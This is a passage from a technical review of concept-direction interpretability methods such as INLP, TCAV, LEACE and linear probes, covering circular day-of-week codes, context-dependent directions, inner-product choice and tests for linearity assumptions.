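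They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, examined each group, and found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday, and found evidence that the models use the circles for this arithmetic. Intervening gives better evidence of this than a picture of a circle, since a circular arrangement could also arise without the model using it.

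INLP can remove a concept encoded as a circle, such as the days of the week. Its classifier for the seven days has seven weight vectors, which together span the plane of the circle, so the first round removes the whole circle. ConceptSHAP can represent the circle with several directions, but a user would have to add up their scores. The best option with TCAV is one vector per day, and the derivative along the Monday vector does not show what would happen if Monday became Tuesday.

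Even when a concept's values lie on a circle, the points between them may not be meaningful, so small steps around the circle may not produce small changes in the concept. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for days of the week. Engels and colleagues had reported that a word like "early" shifts a day towards the one before it, as if the circle represented continuous time. The new study ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that combine 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The hour shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to the hour's. Moving the day's vector along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, but moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web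 text, the representations also clustered around the seven days rather than between them.

The researchers also measured how strongly a late layer responds to a very small change of $h$ in an early one. The response was weakest when $h$ represented one of the seven days and stronger between them. This is a problem for any method based on derivatives, because real inputs lie where small steps have the least effect, even though moving all the way from one day to the next does change the output. The pattern was less pronounced when they changed $h$ in a layer close to the output, and they tested one concept in three models, so it is too early to say how common the pattern is. For a concept with separate states, though, replacing one state with another seems a better test than taking a small step.

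### Directions that change with the context

A direction can also encode a concept fully for one kind of input and not at all for another. Suppose a network stores food quality as $(F, 0)$ for restaurant meals and as $(0, F)$ for deliveries, and the head computes $3 + h_1$. Better food adds two stars to a restaurant review and nothing to a delivery review. If both kinds are equally common, the difference of means is proportional to $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the derivative along it is 0.71 for every review, which is wrong for both kinds. A CAV trained only on restaurant reviews gives a derivative of 1 for every review, and one trained only on delivery reviews gives 0.

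TCAV is particularly vulnerable when a concept's direction differs between kinds of input, because users often collect the concept examples from a different source than the class they test. For example, a "striped" vector trained largely on fabrics and walls must also represent stripes on zebras.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this assumption on 46 image networks. One of their ten concepts was the change from two to three, which they studied in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each set of images, they matched every picture of a two with a similar picture of a three and subtracted the representations. They then computed

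$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_k,\, \hat{v}_{-k}\right),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the difference for pair $k$ and $\hat{v}_{-k}$ is the average difference over all other pairs. A high value means that the pairs agree on a direction. To see whether the direction carries over, they compared the average from one set of images with the single differences in another, and used random pairs of images as a baseline.

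| Concept | Tests above the baseline within one set | Tests above the baseline between sets |
|---|---|---|
| two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| all ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Nearly every network had a direction for "one more" in pictures of fingers, but in more than half of the comparisons that direction did not work on another kind of picture. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons for two and three were no better than the baseline, but in CLIP, which learns from images with captions, all 12 were better.

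Doing better than random pairs is a weak test, however. CLIP's average cosines were 0.51 to 0.74 within a set of images but only 0.08 to 0.29 between sets. If the directions were the same across sets, the two ranges would be close. So even the networks that pass the test have, at best, a weak common direction for this concept. But the pairs are only approximate, since two handwritten digits also differ in slant and thickness, which lowers the cosines both within and between sets. Sonthalia and colleagues also found that networks with more consistent directions within sets tended to have more consistent directions between them, so the problem may shrink in better networks.

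### Right angles depend on the inner product

The length of a vector and the angle between two vectors seem to be facts about the network, but they depend on a choice of coordinates that the network's outputs do not settle. In a language model, the last step takes the inner product of the representation $h$ with a vector $\gamma_y$ for each possible next word $y$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(Mh) \cdot (M^{-\top}\gamma_y) = h \cdot \gamma_y.$$

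A model that stored $Mh$ and adjusted its word vectors to match would therefore leave each word's probability unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states a slightly more general version of this invariance, which also allows shifting all the word vectors by the same amount.

Such a map can change angles a lot. For example, $M(h_1, h_2) = (h_1 + h_2,\, h_2)$ sends the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The same map turns $(F, E)$ into $(F + E, E)$, the representation in the earlier example of gushing reviews. One round of INLP on $(F, E)$ removes the food and leaves the enthusiasm intact, but on $(F + E, E)$ it leaves the food partly readable. So an orthogonal projection can have different results in two networks that compute the same function.

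Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed replacing the inner product given by the coordinates with a "causal inner product", which makes two concepts orthogonal if each can vary freely without the other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, this puts reading a concept and steering with it into one geometric framework. The choice is reasonable, but it builds in an assumption about which concepts can vary separately, so the right angles between those concepts don't count as a discovery.

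A change of coordinates can alter cosine similarities even when the network's function stays the same. This affects ConceptSHAP, which scores parts of an input by their cosine with a direction, and checks for entangled CAVs, which compare cosines between vectors. The derivative along a difference of means is safer, unless the vector is rescaled to length 1, because the gradient and the vector change in ways that cancel. LEACE is also safe because its output changes along with the coordinates.

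### How far simple directions get

Straight directions can still be a reasonable starting point. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reviews a large body of work and concludes that many high-level concepts, but not all, behave as approximately linear features.

The broadest recent test, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), used 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 matched stories for each side written by language models. The direction for a pair is the difference between the means of its two sides. To test it, the researchers computed the direction from stories in four languages and used it to classify all the stories in a fifth. The median AUROC was at least 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Leaving out one genre instead gave similar results. In language models, these directions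 carry over between contexts far better than "one more" does between pictures.

The directions also picked out real text from 128,000 chats and as many web excerpts. Every pair had at least one passage that another language model confirmed as an example, and nearly all had 16 or more. Adding a direction to a model's representation while it was writing usually shifted the text towards the concept. The three models averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2 that also penalises irrelevant or broken text.

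This is good evidence that one straight direction can detect and steer a wide range of concepts, but weaker evidence that the direction is the right one. The search examined only the highest-ranked passages, so it doesn't show how many examples the directions missed. Quite different vectors can also evidently detect the same concept. Directions from just eight stories per side separated new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such directions for the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

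Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) found similar support in images. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, they made collages of four small pictures each and found one direction for each kind of picture. When they swapped the directions by which two collages differed, they recovered the expected similarity score to within about 10%. But they used only one picture for each kind of object, so every "dog" looked the same, and they could not test whether a direction holds in other contexts.

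A direction that detects a concept well may still have little to do with the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a toxic-language probe's score and which contribute to the model's next-word prediction. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 but changed none of the predicted words. When the features that mattered only to the next word were removed instead, every prediction changed and the probe's score was 101.8. Part of this separation follows from the selection method, which excluded from each group any features the other needed. However, removing the features that mattered to both lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed 38% of the predicted words, so the toxicity direction and the output do depend on some of the same features.

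### Tests for the four assumptions

A researcher can check each assumption separately, and none of the checks requires retraining the network.

| Assumption | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| linear readability | fit a linear probe and several kinds of nonlinear probe, and score them on new data | the nonlinear probes do much better, but not when the labels are random |
| linear response | compute $g(h + tv)$ for steps $t$ up to the size of a real change | the result departs from $g(h) + t\,\nabla g(h) \cdot v$ |
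| one direction | subtract the overall average from the average representation of each value of the concept | the results spread over more than one dimension |
| same direction in every context | estimate the direction in one context and compute its cosine with single changes in another | the cosines are much lower than within a context |

The test for one direction needs a concept with at least three values, since two averages always lie on a line. For a yes-or-no concept, counterfactual pairs can replace the averages. If the changes in $h$ within these pairs point in several clearly different directions, a single vector can't represent them all. The table's test for context also needs counterfactual pairs, or at least matched examples like those Sonthalia and colleagues used.

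A failure that looks like one row of the table can have its cause in another. In the sarcasm example, a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, which suggests a curved code, but the cause is a direction that reverses with context. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$ among the sincere reviews and $(-2, 0)$ among the sarcastic ones, so the two cancel in the pooled data. A linear probe is perfect within each group, and a separate CAV for each would give the right sign for the effect of food. It is worth splitting the data by any context that might matter before giving up on a linear method.
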